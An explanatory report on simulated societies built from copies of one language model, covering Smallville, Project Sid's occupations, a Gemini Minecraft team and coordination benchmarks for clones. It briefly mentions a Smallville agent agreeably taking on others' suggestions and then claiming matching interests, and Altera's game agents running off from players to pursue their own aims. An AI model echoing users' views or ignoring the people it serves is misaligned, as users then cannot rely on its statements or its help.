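# Specialization and Social Conventions in Simulated Populations of One Language Model

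## What is a society made from one language model?

A society made from one language model is a computer simulation in which many agents live, talk and work together, and the same model produces all their words and actions. This report calls such a group a one-model population and each running agent a copy, or instance, of the model. A group whose agents run on different models is a mixed population. Since 2023, researchers have built one-model populations in virtual towns, in the video game Minecraft and in simple coordination games. They report that copies take up occupations, pass on news and settle on shared names for things. Any lasting difference between copies needs explaining because they run on the same model, and so does agreement, because they may agree simply by being copies.

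### From a model to an agent

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the text is complete. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour. They are set during training and don't change in ordinary use.

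The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents a call as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. For an answer to depend on an earlier event, a program has to put that event back into the prompt. Chatbots do this by resending the earlier conversation out of the user's sight.

A model's context is everything it receives in one call. In simulated societies, the prompt is the part of the context that an experimenter writes beforehand, with instructions, background and perhaps a name and a personality. Tools are operations the model can request in writing, such as searching a database or, in a game, digging up a block. Anthropic briefly defines an agent as a model using tools in a loop. The harness is the program that runs the loop, assembles the input for each call and carries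 out the requested actions. Context has a size limit, and the model's recall gets worse as the context fills up, so a long-lived agent also needs a memory. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this memory as notes stored outside the context and fetched later.

Smallville, the virtual town in Park, Morris and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023), shows how such a loop turns text into action. It had 25 agents, all running on gpt3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. At each time step the harness writes down in plain English what an agent can perceive and files it in that agent's "memory stream". It then scores the stored memories on three counts:

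- **Recency** decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself assigned when the memory was new. Tidying a room got a 2, asking someone on a date an 8.
- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation.

The harness rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores for each memory. It puts the highest-scoring memories that fit into a prompt, together with a summary of the agent and the time of day, and the model states whether the agent should react or continue with its plan. Suppose the resulting action is "making espresso for a customer". The harness moves the agent's figure to the counter and switches the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". Any agent within sight gets a new entry in its memory, and the loop repeats. The same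 memory stream also holds daily plans and occasional "reflections", which are general conclusions the model draws from recent memories.

All of this is hard to describe without verbs like "remember" and "decide". Park and colleagues use them too, but explain in a footnote that the verbs are shorthand and don't imply genuine agency.

### What can still differ between copies

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain because it makes behaviour possible without determining it. Behaviour also depends on what surrounds the weights, which can differ between copies in several ways.

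The prompt is the most direct. One paragraph of text can turn one copy into a pharmacist and another into a music student.

Chance also affects what the model writes. The program usually draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. With two candidate tokens scored 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should give identical texts.

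In practice, copies of one model often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked an open model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. The resulting rounding errors occasionally change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

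Chance may add less variety than one would expect. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, at temperature 1. They measured how similar a model's 50 answers were on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases the average was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this measure exaggerates the similarity, because answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. However, pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so the objection does not fully explain the effect. In their own count of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% included a river, and there was a long tail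 of rarer images such as pickpockets and glaciers. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity. This suggests that in a one-model population, copies with the same prompt will start out giving similar answers, with a few exceptions, and that differences in what they read will usually matter more than chance.

Agents that share a model read different text as soon as they have different experiences. When Park and colleagues removed the Smallville agent Abigail Chen's access to her stored observations, she denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. With the same weights and her memories restored, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Van Duijn and colleagues go further, treating memory as the source of an agent's identity and expecting agents with better memories to develop their own personalities.

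An agent's position also matters because its surroundings determine what enters its context. In one test in *Project Sid* (2024), a set of Minecraft simulations by the developer Altera.AL, 25 agents received the same instruction to explore and gather items. After half an hour, some had found fewer than 5 kinds of item and others had found 30 to 40, mainly because some had started in resource-rich areas and others in caves.

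The order of moves can make identical copies diverge. If two copies face one unclaimed fishing rod, whichever acts first gets it, and the other must then act in a world where somebody else is fishing. Their contexts keep drifting apart because each action changes what both will read next. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that small variations in one agent's output cascade through the later interaction, so a repeat of the same simulation can take a quite different course.

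### Occupation, convention, aim

Specialized roles, collective rules and religious transmission are different kinds of thing, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Accounts of AI societies tend to list everything that develops in them together. The summary of *Project Sid*, for example, names all three as signs of progress towards a civilization.

An agent's occupation is the kind of work it does, and a population shows specialization when its agents have different occupations and the differences last. A convention is an arbitrary choice that everyone in a group makes because the others make it, like driving on the left. A population can have both at once, so its agents can become less alike in their work while becoming more alike in other ways.

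An agent's aim is what its work is for. A subgoal is an aim the agent pursues because it serves some further goal, while a final aim is one it pursues for its own sake. For example, a baker and a carpenter might both want their village to survive. The baker wants flour to make bread, and bread to feed the village. The carpenter wants timber to mend roofs. They do different work and may even quarrel if the baker wants the last of the wood for the oven, but they share a final aim and differ only in their subgoals. Conversely, two neighbouring bakers could have the same occupation but conflicting final aims, if one wants to feed the village and the other wants to ruin the competition.

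A baker who cares about the village and one who has come to value baking for itself look the same on an ordinary day. They would act differently if baking stopped serving the village, say because a trader started delivering free bread. The first would look for other useful work, while the second would go on baking. Tests for differing aims among AI agents need a situation like this.

This distinction is easy to miss in practice. *Project Sid* identified its agents' occupations by having a language model read the goals they had generated, so "farmer" in its results is a label for a series of stated goals. Those goals could all be subgoals of one larger goal. An agent's own account of its interests is weak evidence too. In Smallville, other agents kept suggesting additions to a party that the café worker Isabella Rodriguez was planning, including a Shakespeare reading. She rarely refused, and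 when later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that this resulted from the training that makes chatbots agreeable.

### Smallville and its successors

Simulated societies are much older than language models, but their agents used to follow a few hand-coded rules and exchange abstract signals. Smallville was an early demonstration that a general-purpose language model could replace those rules. Its builders wrote a paragraph about each of the 25 residents. John Lin's paragraph described him as a shopkeeper at the Willow Market and Pharmacy who loves to help people, and also described his wife, son, colleague and opinion of the neighbours. The harness loaded each phrase into his memory before the simulation began.

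The simulation then ran for two game days. At the start, only Isabella knew that she was planning a Valentine's Day party; by the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew. The number who knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight. The share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Of the twelve agents who heard about the party, five came. Of the seven who did not, three said other commitments kept them away, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

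The spread of the invitation was emergent, meaning that it arose from the agents' interaction and nobody had specified it for any individual agent. The experimenters had set Isabella's intention and a secret crush that led one guest to invite another, but no agent's paragraph contained an instruction to pass the news along. John Lin, by contrast, opened the pharmacy counter by 9 a.m. because his description made him a pharmacy shopkeeper. His role was assigned before the first interaction, so watching him work can't show that a society of copies develops pharmacists. An experiment can show that a role or behavior is emergent only if the prompts don't specify it.

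Many later simulations kept the written biographies, often for good reasons. *Infected Smallville* (2025), which examines how the threat of disease changes agents' social lives, reused the town with the newer model GPT-4.1-mini and again gave 25 agents their occupations, traits and relationships in advance. Other simulations used more agents. *Project Sid* reached 500 in the run it analysed, and more than 1,000 in runs that overloaded the game server. Van Duijn and colleagues follow this growth to AgentSociety, a simulated city with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social-media simulator for up to a million, which saves computing power by leaving many agents inactive at any moment. Adding agents does not solve the problem of the pharmacist, because assigned roles are still assigned in a population of any size.

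Van Duijn and colleagues treat assigned and emergent interaction as two ends of a spectrum, and *Project Sid* spans much of it. It gave its agents distinct occupations for an experiment on taxation and distinct personalities for one on friendships. In the experiment on specialization, all the agents had the same personality and community goal, so only that experiment can provide evidence about whether occupations emerge.

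Even with identical prompts, researchers need a further step to find out what produced a result. They usually run an ablation, which means repeating the experiment with one component removed to see what changes. Park and colleagues interviewed their agents with the full design and with parts of the memory system switched off, then had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On a rating scale similar to the one used for chess players, the full design scored 29.9. The score fell to 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections and plans, and 21.2 with no access to the memory stream. Answers that paid human workers wrote in the agents' voices scored 23.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from the score of the version without memory.

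These figures measure how convincing an agent is in an interview. All versions drew on the same two-day history, which the complete agents had produced, so the comparison can't show how the town would have developed if its residents had lacked reflection or plans from the start. To learn how a component affects specialization, researchers would have to rerun the whole society without it.

Suppose copies of one model start with the same instructions and end up as farmers and guards, or all come to use the same word. How much of that came from their interaction, and how much from the prompt or from what the model had learned from human writing? Do the farmers and guards come to have different goals, or are they dividing the work toward a shared one?

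## How did identical agents in Project Sid end up in different occupations?

Altera's researchers ran 30 agents for 20 minutes in one Minecraft village, giving them all the same personality and goal. They assigned no occupations, but *Project Sid* reports that the agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept those roles. One reason is that each agent kept reading about what the others were doing. Another is that one prompt was worded almost as a request for an occupation.

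### One description for thirty villagers

The agents shared a short description, which said that each one was independent and preferred to work alone, and was expressive and let others know what it was doing. It also gave every agent a memory of five places: the village square with its market and town hall, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, a cave with coal, iron and diamond ore, and some farmland. The community goal was to survive together and create an efficient village.

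The agents had different names, and they may have started from different spots. *Project Sid* lists the traits, the remembered places and the goal as common to all agents, but does not list the starting point among them. In the one sample configuration it prints, for an agent called Loyd, the farmland is about 40 blocks from his starting point, the forest 90, the cave 110 and the pasture 250. These distances would have been slightly different for an agent who started on the other side of the square.

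Four of the five places that every agent remembered suggest a trade. Farmland, ore, trees and livestock suggest farming, mining, woodcutting and herding, so an agent had these options before it met anyone. Because every agent had the same list, the list does not explain which agent took up which trade.

A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, so the experiment followed the agents' occupations, such as farming, for only one in-game day.

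### How an agent chose its work

The agents ran on an architecture that Altera named PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). Its ten modules run at the same time but at different speeds, and all of them read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Many of the modules are just a language model with a particular prompt. In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, explains that one prompt has the model work out what to say and another what to do, and that the modules can pass results to each other because they all use plain language.

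An agent's separate modules can contradict each other. In an example from *Project Sid*, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module answers "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO addresses this with a module called the Cognitive Controller, which receives a filtered selection of the agent's information, forms one intention, and passes it to both speech and action. Occupations depend on this consistency, because if an agent says it is farming and then wanders off, its neighbours will still plan as though it were farming.

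In the specialization experiment, the path from a neighbour's activity to an agent's own work had four steps:

1. The social awareness module turns what an agent has picked up about the others into short profiles of their goals and intentions.
2. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the harness fills in a prompt with the agent's name, the community goal, the two traits, the profiles of the others and the agent's current subgoal. The model answers with one sentence, which becomes the agent's subgoal from then on. *Project Sid* calls it a "social goal".
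3. The Cognitive Controller receives that sentence when it forms an intention, and other modules convert the intention into speech and Minecraft actions.
4. The neighbours notice, their profiles of the agent change, and so does the text that goes into their own next prompt.

Suppose Loyd's first subgoal is to grow food, and he tells people so, as his traits require. When the model next picks a subgoal for the agent beside him, the prompt includes the fact that Loyd is farming. If the model reasons that the village now has food but no wood, the second agent goes to gather wood, and a third agent's prompt will mention both of them. The model picks a subgoal for each agent every 5 to 10 seconds, or 120 to 240 times in a run, which makes 3,600 to 7,200 decisions across the village.

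According to Altera's launch post, *What is Project Sid?*, agents made the fastest technological progress when they were highly driven and talked little, but these agents failed at tasks that required them to adjust their goals to each other. Altera therefore compromised by letting agents keep their own goals while exposing them to social influence. The prompt in step 2 includes both.

### Counting the occupations

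After the run, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned a role to each rolling set of five subgoals from each agent. If every decision counts as one subgoal, a set covers 25 to 50 seconds of the agent's activity.

One set of subgoals that GPT-4o labelled "farmer" contains five slightly different versions of the same sentence about focusing on farming to ensure a stable food supply. Another set starts with a subgoal about breeding animals, followed by four about collecting wood, stone and iron, and *Project Sid* presents it as a farmer turning into a gatherer. Most agents changed little over the run, but roles differed widely between agents.

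Altera then ran the village without the social awareness module, so agents could no longer form profiles of each other. In this run, the agents took on similar roles and did not keep them.

*Project Sid* measures the variety of roles by their entropy. If p_i is the share of agents in role i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. If 30 agents are spread evenly over six roles, each share is 1/6 and the entropy is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. If 27 agents farm and 3 stand guard, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. The entropy is zero if all 30 farm, and reaches its maximum of about 4.91 bits if they all have different roles.

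Entropy describes how agents are distributed across roles at one moment. If the agents in the six-role village all changed jobs every minute but there were always five in each role, entropy would stay at 2.58 even though nobody had specialized. Showing specialization therefore also requires a record of each agent's role over time, which *Project Sid* provides.

The figure also depends on how GPT-4o separates one role from another. It labelled one agent an "engineer" although all five of its subgoals were about building an automated farm, and *Project Sid* says "farmer" would also have been correct. In the six-role example, counting five such engineers as farmers would lower the entropy from 2.58 to 2.25 bits without any change in the agents' behaviour.

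Altera gave two further sets of villages different community goals but left the agents' traits and remembered places unchanged. Agents in one set were to create a military society with advanced technology and strong defences, and those in the other an artistic village with thriving culture and architecture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. The range of occupations therefore depended heavily on the one-sentence goal Altera had written and on what the model associates with armies and art.

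The roles so far come from what the agents planned, but Altera also compared them with what the agents did in the game. Artists kept picking flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role. This comparison is useful because a language model can easily generate a sentence about farming while its agent does something else, as happened with Abby and the pickaxe.

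The actions may be less exclusive to each role than they look. Altera rescaled the counts both within each role and across roles so that very common actions wouldn't hide rare ones. After this rescaling, an action that happened only twice in a run, both times by a fisher, looks just as typical of fishers as one they performed two hundred times. *Project Sid* is also inconsistent about how much data the comparison used, mentioning three simulations in the main text but only one in the chart's caption.

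### What the prompt had already settled

*Project Sid* sets the standard that specialization should arise through interaction and experience, "without explicit direction or constraints". The prompt from step 2, printed in the paper's appendix, contains some explicit direction and some constraints.

The prompt has the model find "one subgoal aligned with your goal". An agent that can name only one subgoal at a time has to be narrower than a person playing Minecraft alone, who must do a bit of everything to have food and tools. When GPT-4o later reads five of these narrow subgoals in a row, it will usually find an occupation that seems to fit them.

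The agents also received a list of what everyone else was doing, with no instruction to do something different. A model that read about ten farmers could just as well have concluded that it should farm too. Instead, the agents chose different occupations, and the ablation suggests that the list caused this, because agents without it made similar choices. This is the experiment's best candidate for an emergent result, although the agents had some encouragement to diversify from a trait about preferring to work solo and a community goal containing the word "efficient".

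Much of the persistence has a simpler explanation. The prompt includes the agent's current subgoal and an instruction to keep it unless it has already been accomplished. An agent that wants oak planks for a shelter will have them in a few minutes and then need a new subgoal, but an open-ended subgoal such as ensuring a stable food supply is never finished. Once the model has written a subgoal like that, following the instruction means copying it forward every few seconds. The farmer's five nearly identical subgoals appear to be the result of this copying.

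If the agents without the social awareness module had the same instruction, then under this explanation their roles should have lasted too, but they didn't. Perhaps knowing about the others led the model to phrase subgoals as ongoing responsibilities, while agents without that knowledge went from one small task to the next. Or perhaps switching off the module also changed the prompt. *Project Sid* includes only one version of the prompt, so we can't tell from the ablation which explanation is right.

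The prompt also forbids building, in capital letters, and forbids choosing to be a builder, probably because the agents couldn't see and were poor at spatial reasoning, which made them bad at putting up structures. But builder is probably the first occupation a model would think of in a game about placing blocks, so removing it pushes agents toward others. The comparison of actions still includes some "builders", who crafted fences, so either the ban didn't fully work or GPT-4o overlooked it.

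Altera decided that Loyd would have one narrow task at a time, keep to it, and know what his neighbours were doing, but it did not decide that he would farm. MIT Technology Review wrote in November 2024, in a passage quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, that the agents had developed specialist roles after "just a nudge through text prompting" and with no further input from their creators. Nobody needed to step in during a run, but the agents received the nudge again every 5 to 10 seconds.

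### Roles without the Sid prompt

A more recent run shows that copies of one model can divide up work without such a prompt. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents, all running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The instructions let the agents decide how to share the work and contained no roles, no rule about keeping a subgoal and no automatic summary of what the others were doing. The agents had an in-game chat and a shared memory for notes.

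Ten minutes into the game, an agent named janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute another agent, auratian, answered with a different plan, and a third, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!" Gyldenia then looked for food, beds and flint, while a fourth agent, bulicame, went down to mine diamonds. Janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the next part of the game. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

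These agents chose their roles by negotiating openly, whereas the Sid villagers had arrived at theirs by reading profiles of each other. Their roles were also less fixed than the villagers'. The forager gyldenia later destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept healing the dragon, and bulicame, who had started in the mines, struck the final blow. Faldor and colleagues count this as specialization, and the four did contribute different things, but a Sid farmer who changed tasks this often would probably have appeared to have no steady role. The agents could adapt because no instruction tied them to a subgoal, and a long expedition needs different work at different stages. A single run with four agents can't show how regularly such a division appears, but it does make it unlikely that only the wording of the Sid prompt can produce one.

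### What three runs can show

Altera ran each version of the village three times, for a total of 90 agents per version. These agents are not independent observations, because if one agent in a village takes up fishing, the other 29 read about it and may choose differently.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this directly in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They made groups of eight copies, gave each copy a private briefing, and had the groups discuss a budget over 30 rounds. Every copy answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Copies that had talked changed their answers more than copies that got the same briefings but didn't talk. The difference, summed over five personality traits, was 0.92 points in one budget scenario and 0.91 in the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an interacting group counts as one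 observation.

Counted that way, the comparison between villages with and without the social awareness module has only three observations on each side. A standard way to test such a difference is to calculate how often one at least as large would appear if the six results were split into two groups of three at random. There are 20 such splits. Even if all three normal villages had higher entropy than all three ablated ones, that split and the same split with the groups swapped would make up 2 of the 20, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zheng and colleagues faced the same limit in a side experiment that compared three runs with three others, and called the result exploratory.

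The effect in *Project Sid* may still be real, since it has a plausible mechanism and appeared in both the persistence and the variety of roles. Claims that a role never appeared have weaker support, because a strategist missing from three artistic villages could still appear in a fourth.

The Sid ablation also lacks a control that the budget experiment had. In that experiment, some copies spent their 30 rounds writing alone, with as many calls to the model as the copies that talked to a partner. Their answers shifted 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of copies that only had the briefings, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. So a good part of what looked like social influence may have come simply from producing a lot of text. A similar control for Sid would be a village whose agents read equally long profiles of people in some other village. It would show whether agents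 needed to know about their actual neighbours to end up in different occupations, or whether any varied reading would have had that effect.

### The priest who bribed the town

Most people who have heard of Project Sid know it from stories that are not in the paper. Altera announced the project in early September 2024, almost two months before the paper's date of 31 October. According to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, the launch video described a priest who traded more than anyone else in the simulation because he was bribing townsfolk to convert. VIVE's *AI World-Building in Minecraft* (2024) retold Altera's story of a farmer named Olivia, who wanted to travel after hearing about an adventurer's life but stayed because the other villagers begged her to. VIVE, which makes virtual-reality headsets, added that nobody outside Altera had seen or verified the data.

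In the specialization experiment, a farmer went on farming at least partly because the prompt included an instruction to keep the same subgoal. The story about Olivia, a farmer whom social pressure kept in her job, would be closer to how this works among people, but *Project Sid* contains no record of her or of any bribes. The pa­per does describe priests, in the 500-agent run used to study the spread of memes and religion, but Altera had written their zeal to convert others into their descriptions.

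That run can't serve as a larger version of the specialization experiment either, because a language model had generated a personality for each of the other 480 agents in advance. One sample agent, Nona, is laid-back and avoids work. If she had ended up doing something different from her neighbours, her description would have been enough to explain it.

Yang told Mitchell a story that includes both planned and unplanned behaviour. Some agents couldn't find certain villagers, decided they were lost and went to the mayor, who called for a search party and told his son about it. The son had recently converted to the priest's pasta-themed religion and combined the search with a religious event. Soon agents were planting torches all over to guide the missing villagers home. Yang called this completely emergent and said the company had only told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to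 run the town. The torches are a good example of unplanned behaviour, but the roles of mayor and priest came from the company's instructions. Yang also said that the company prompts its agents to be pro-social, and that telling a model it is human is almost enough to make it so.

Data support at least one of the launch claims. According to the video, the agents had collected 32% of all the items in Minecraft, five times more than any individual agent on record. *Project Sid* reports that 49 agents collected about 320 of roughly 1,000 items over four hours. But the claim compares a group's combined total with the totals of single agents, and the 49 worked under the same conditions as an earlier test in which Altera had placed the agents too far apart to meet. The record is therefore little evidence of the collaboration that the launch advertised.

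### From villagers to spreadsheets

Altera had hoped to sell its agents as companions for players. In early 2025 Yang told Mitchell that about half a million people had tried them, and that a town of AI agents on the game platform Roblox would come next. Players were often frustrated because, as Yang recalled in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, an agent would say that it wanted to do its own thing and run away. BBC Science Focus compares this to a thought experiment about a machine that ignores everyone in pursuit of its goal. The agents' prompts may be a simpler explanation, since those in the specialization experiment described the villagers as independent and preferring to work solo, but Altera has not published the prompts of the agents that players met.

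The company changed its name to Fundamental Research Labs and moved to office software. Prosus (2025), whose venture arm led the investment, announced a $30 million funding round in August 2025, while Built In's *Fundamental Research Labs Secures $33M Series A for Developing AI Agents* (2025) gives $33 million. By then the company's products were Fairies, a general assistant, and Shortcut, an agent that works in Excel. Fundamental Research Labs (2026) announced in November that it had hired Brett Caughran, a former hedge-fund investor, to help build AI tools for professional investors.

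The company has not published a follow-up to the village experiments. In June 2025, the public repository for *Project Sid* contained the paper, a short introduction and a picture, but no code or data. Anyone who wants to test what happens without the instruction to keep the same subgoal will have to rebuild the simulation.

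## Why do identical agents often pick the same task?

The Sid villagers took up different occupations while each could read summaries of what the others were doing. Without that information, copies that choose at the same moment tend to make the same choice. Suppose two copies enter a village that needs a farmer and a woodcutter. Both receive the same description, so both have the same probability of choosing to farm. If the model strongly favours farming, the village will probably get two farmers and no woodcutter. If it favours neither task, the copies will still make the same choice half the time. A more capable model doesn't help, because any reason one copy finds for cutting wood is just as likely to occur to the other.

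### The odds of choosing differently

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory of Scene* that two copies choosing independently among K tasks, with the same probabilities, pick different tasks with probability at most 1 − 1/K. If each copy picks task k with probability p_k, both pick it with probability p_k², so the chance that they pick the same task is p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K². This sum is smallest when all tasks are equally likely, and then it equals K × (1/K)² = 1/K.

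For N copies, with N no larger than K, equal probabilities are again the best case. Imagine going through the copies' choices one by one. The second copy misses the first one's task with probability 1 − 1/K, the third has two tasks to miss, and so on, which gives

P(all different) ≤ (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

The chance that identical copies all choose different tasks follows the birthday problem, with tasks in place of birthdays. With eight tasks, two copies choose differently at most 87.5% of the time. For four copies the limit is 7/8 × 6/8 × 5/8, or about 41%, and for eight copies it is about 0.24%. However, identical copies can all choose the same task every time. The chance that N copies do so is the sum of p_k^N over all tasks, where p_k is the probability that the model picks task k, and this sum reaches 1 if the model always picks the same task.

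Real models usually fall well short of the limit because they choose some tasks more often than others. With eight tasks the limit is 87.5%, but if a model picks one task 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, two copies choose differently only about half the time. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities and brings that rate closer to 87.5%, but never above it. It also makes the copies worse at choosing the same task when they need to, since two copies that choose evenly among eight tasks match only 12.5% of the time.

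The limit assumes that the copies draw independently from one distribution. If their inputs differ and the model uses the difference, each copy has its own distribution. Yuan and colleagues measure the gap between two copies' distributions with δ, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no task in common. The chance of choosing different tasks is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/K, and the chance of choosing the same task is at most 1 − δ. Copies can be certain to choose different tasks only if δ is 1, and certain to choose the same task only if δ is 0, so a team that has to do both must be able to switch between these values.

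### Two copies and eight balls

To test this, Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a set of small games for copies of a model that can't talk to each other. In one version, two agents have ten steps to clear eight coloured balls from a table, and both reach for a ball at each step. One agent can pick up a light ball, but if both reach for it, neither gets it. A heavy ball needs both agents. One setting has only light balls, another has only heavy balls, and a mixed setting has four of each. Other versions replace the balls with areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search. The main experiments ran each setting 150 times with copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A run counted as a success only if the agents took every target.

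The agents' prompts were the same except for a label, "Leader" or "Follower", and included a statement that both agents reason in exactly the same way. With light balls at temperature 0, the agents failed every time, with or without the label, although a single agent working alone would have cleared the table in eight steps. The label didn't indicate which balls the leader should take. Both agents reached for the most obvious ball, collided, changed their minds in the same way and collided again. A higher temperature made them act differently on some steps but made them less successful with heavy balls.

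The order of the list mattered more than the label. At temperature 0.7, with a standard prompt to reason about the scene and take the most useful action, the agents succeeded in 40.7% of runs with light targets and 96.7% with heavy ones. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one of the agents, success rose to 94.7% with light targets and fell to 0% with heavy ones. Apparently each agent had been working from the top of its own list. A difference in what two copies see can separate them without any reasoning about each other, even when they need to meet.

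### Predicting what a copy will do

People in this position try to guess what the other person will do. Psychologists call the ability to infer another person's beliefs and intentions "theory of mind". Researchers often prompt agents to imitate it by predicting a teammate's next move and choosing the best response.

Predicting the other agent's choice and avoiding it tends to fail when the agents are copies. Suppose the red ball is the obvious choice. The leader predicts that the follower will reach for red, so it reaches for blue. The follower reasons the same way and also reaches for blue, so they collide. Both predictions are wrong because each agent predicted what it would have done itself before it started predicting. If both had thought one step further and expected the other to switch to blue, they might have collided on green.

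The measured predictions fit this account. They were right more than 90% of the time with heavy targets, where agents should choose alike anyway, but only about 30% of the time with light targets. Seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't improve predictions for light targets.

Still, predicting helped with light targets, because even a wrong guess can send two agents in different directions. Success there rose from 40.7% to 72.7%. With heavy targets, it fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. Success with prediction was 54.0% in the mixed setting and averaged 71.1% over the three settings.

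### A label and a rule

Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Theory of Scene, which prompts each agent to reason about the scene rather than its partner's thoughts. The agent works out whether the targets are already divided up, and whether each one needs all agents at once, only one agent, or several stages in sequence. It then puts the targets in order and takes the part that matches its label. For example, if the list starts with red, blue, green and yellow, the leader might take those four light balls and the follower the other four. If the balls are heavy, both agents start with red. Success rose to 99.3% with light targets, 100% with heavy ones and 99.3% in the mixed setting, an average of 99.6%.

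Yuan and colleagues describe the agents as deriving a division of labour, but their prompt already contained the rule that each agent should take its share by role while the others take the rest. The agents only had to work out which kind of target they faced and which balls were theirs. The experiment shows that copies can reliably apply a common rule, but not whether they would have come up with it. It also mattered that the agents used the rule directly, because adding the same text to the prediction prompt raised success with light targets to 88.7% but lowered it with heavy targets to 68.7%, since the agents still acted on their separate guesses.

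To choose different targets reliably, the agents needed both a rule and labels that told them apart. When the two agents had the Theory of Scene prompt but identical descriptions, they succeeded in 0.7% of runs with light targets at temperature 0. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Either pair of labels carries one bit of information, the smallest difference two agents can have. Raising the temperature to 1 helped much less, with unlabelled agents succeeding in only 11.3% of runs. With heavy targets, where the agents did not need to differ, they always succeeded at temperature 0, with or without labels.

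### Finding a rule without help

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copies of a model could stop making identical choices on their own. Rings of 3, 5 or 11 agents chose between two colours, and each agent aimed to differ from both neighbours. Because each ring had an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours had to share a colour. If all the agents start red, each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue. The whole ring is then blue, so they all switch back.

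The agents could see their own and their neighbours' ID numbers and past colours, and they kept private notes that the program added to their next prompt. Parsaee and colleagues scored each group on how close it stayed to the best possible colouring over 15 steps. A score of 100 meant the group had the best possible colouring throughout, and 0 meant it made no progress.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
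|---|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random choices | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| Simple algorithm that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

Copies of o3 did only slightly better than random choice on the smaller rings, and the simple algorithm beat them on all three rings. Their advantage over random agents was that they hardly ever made a colouring worse, which random agents often did. GPT-4.1 Nano did far worse than random choice, as one would expect of agents that keep making the same move at the same time.

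In their notes, the o3 agents at first planned to pick whichever colour their neighbours weren't using. After several rounds of switching back and forth, some wrote that they should wait a turn to see whether the neighbours resolved the clash. Waiting can only help if some agents don't wait. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and a step later the ring had reached its best state. The agents ran at temperature 1, so random sampling had probably made their notes differ enough to break the pattern.

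In a few extra trials on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 found a more dependable solution, in which the agent with the smallest number switches and the others stay. This solution again combines a label with a rule, but here the model came up with the rule itself. Parsaee and colleagues ran too few of these trials to show how often it would do so.

### When the partner is known to be a copy

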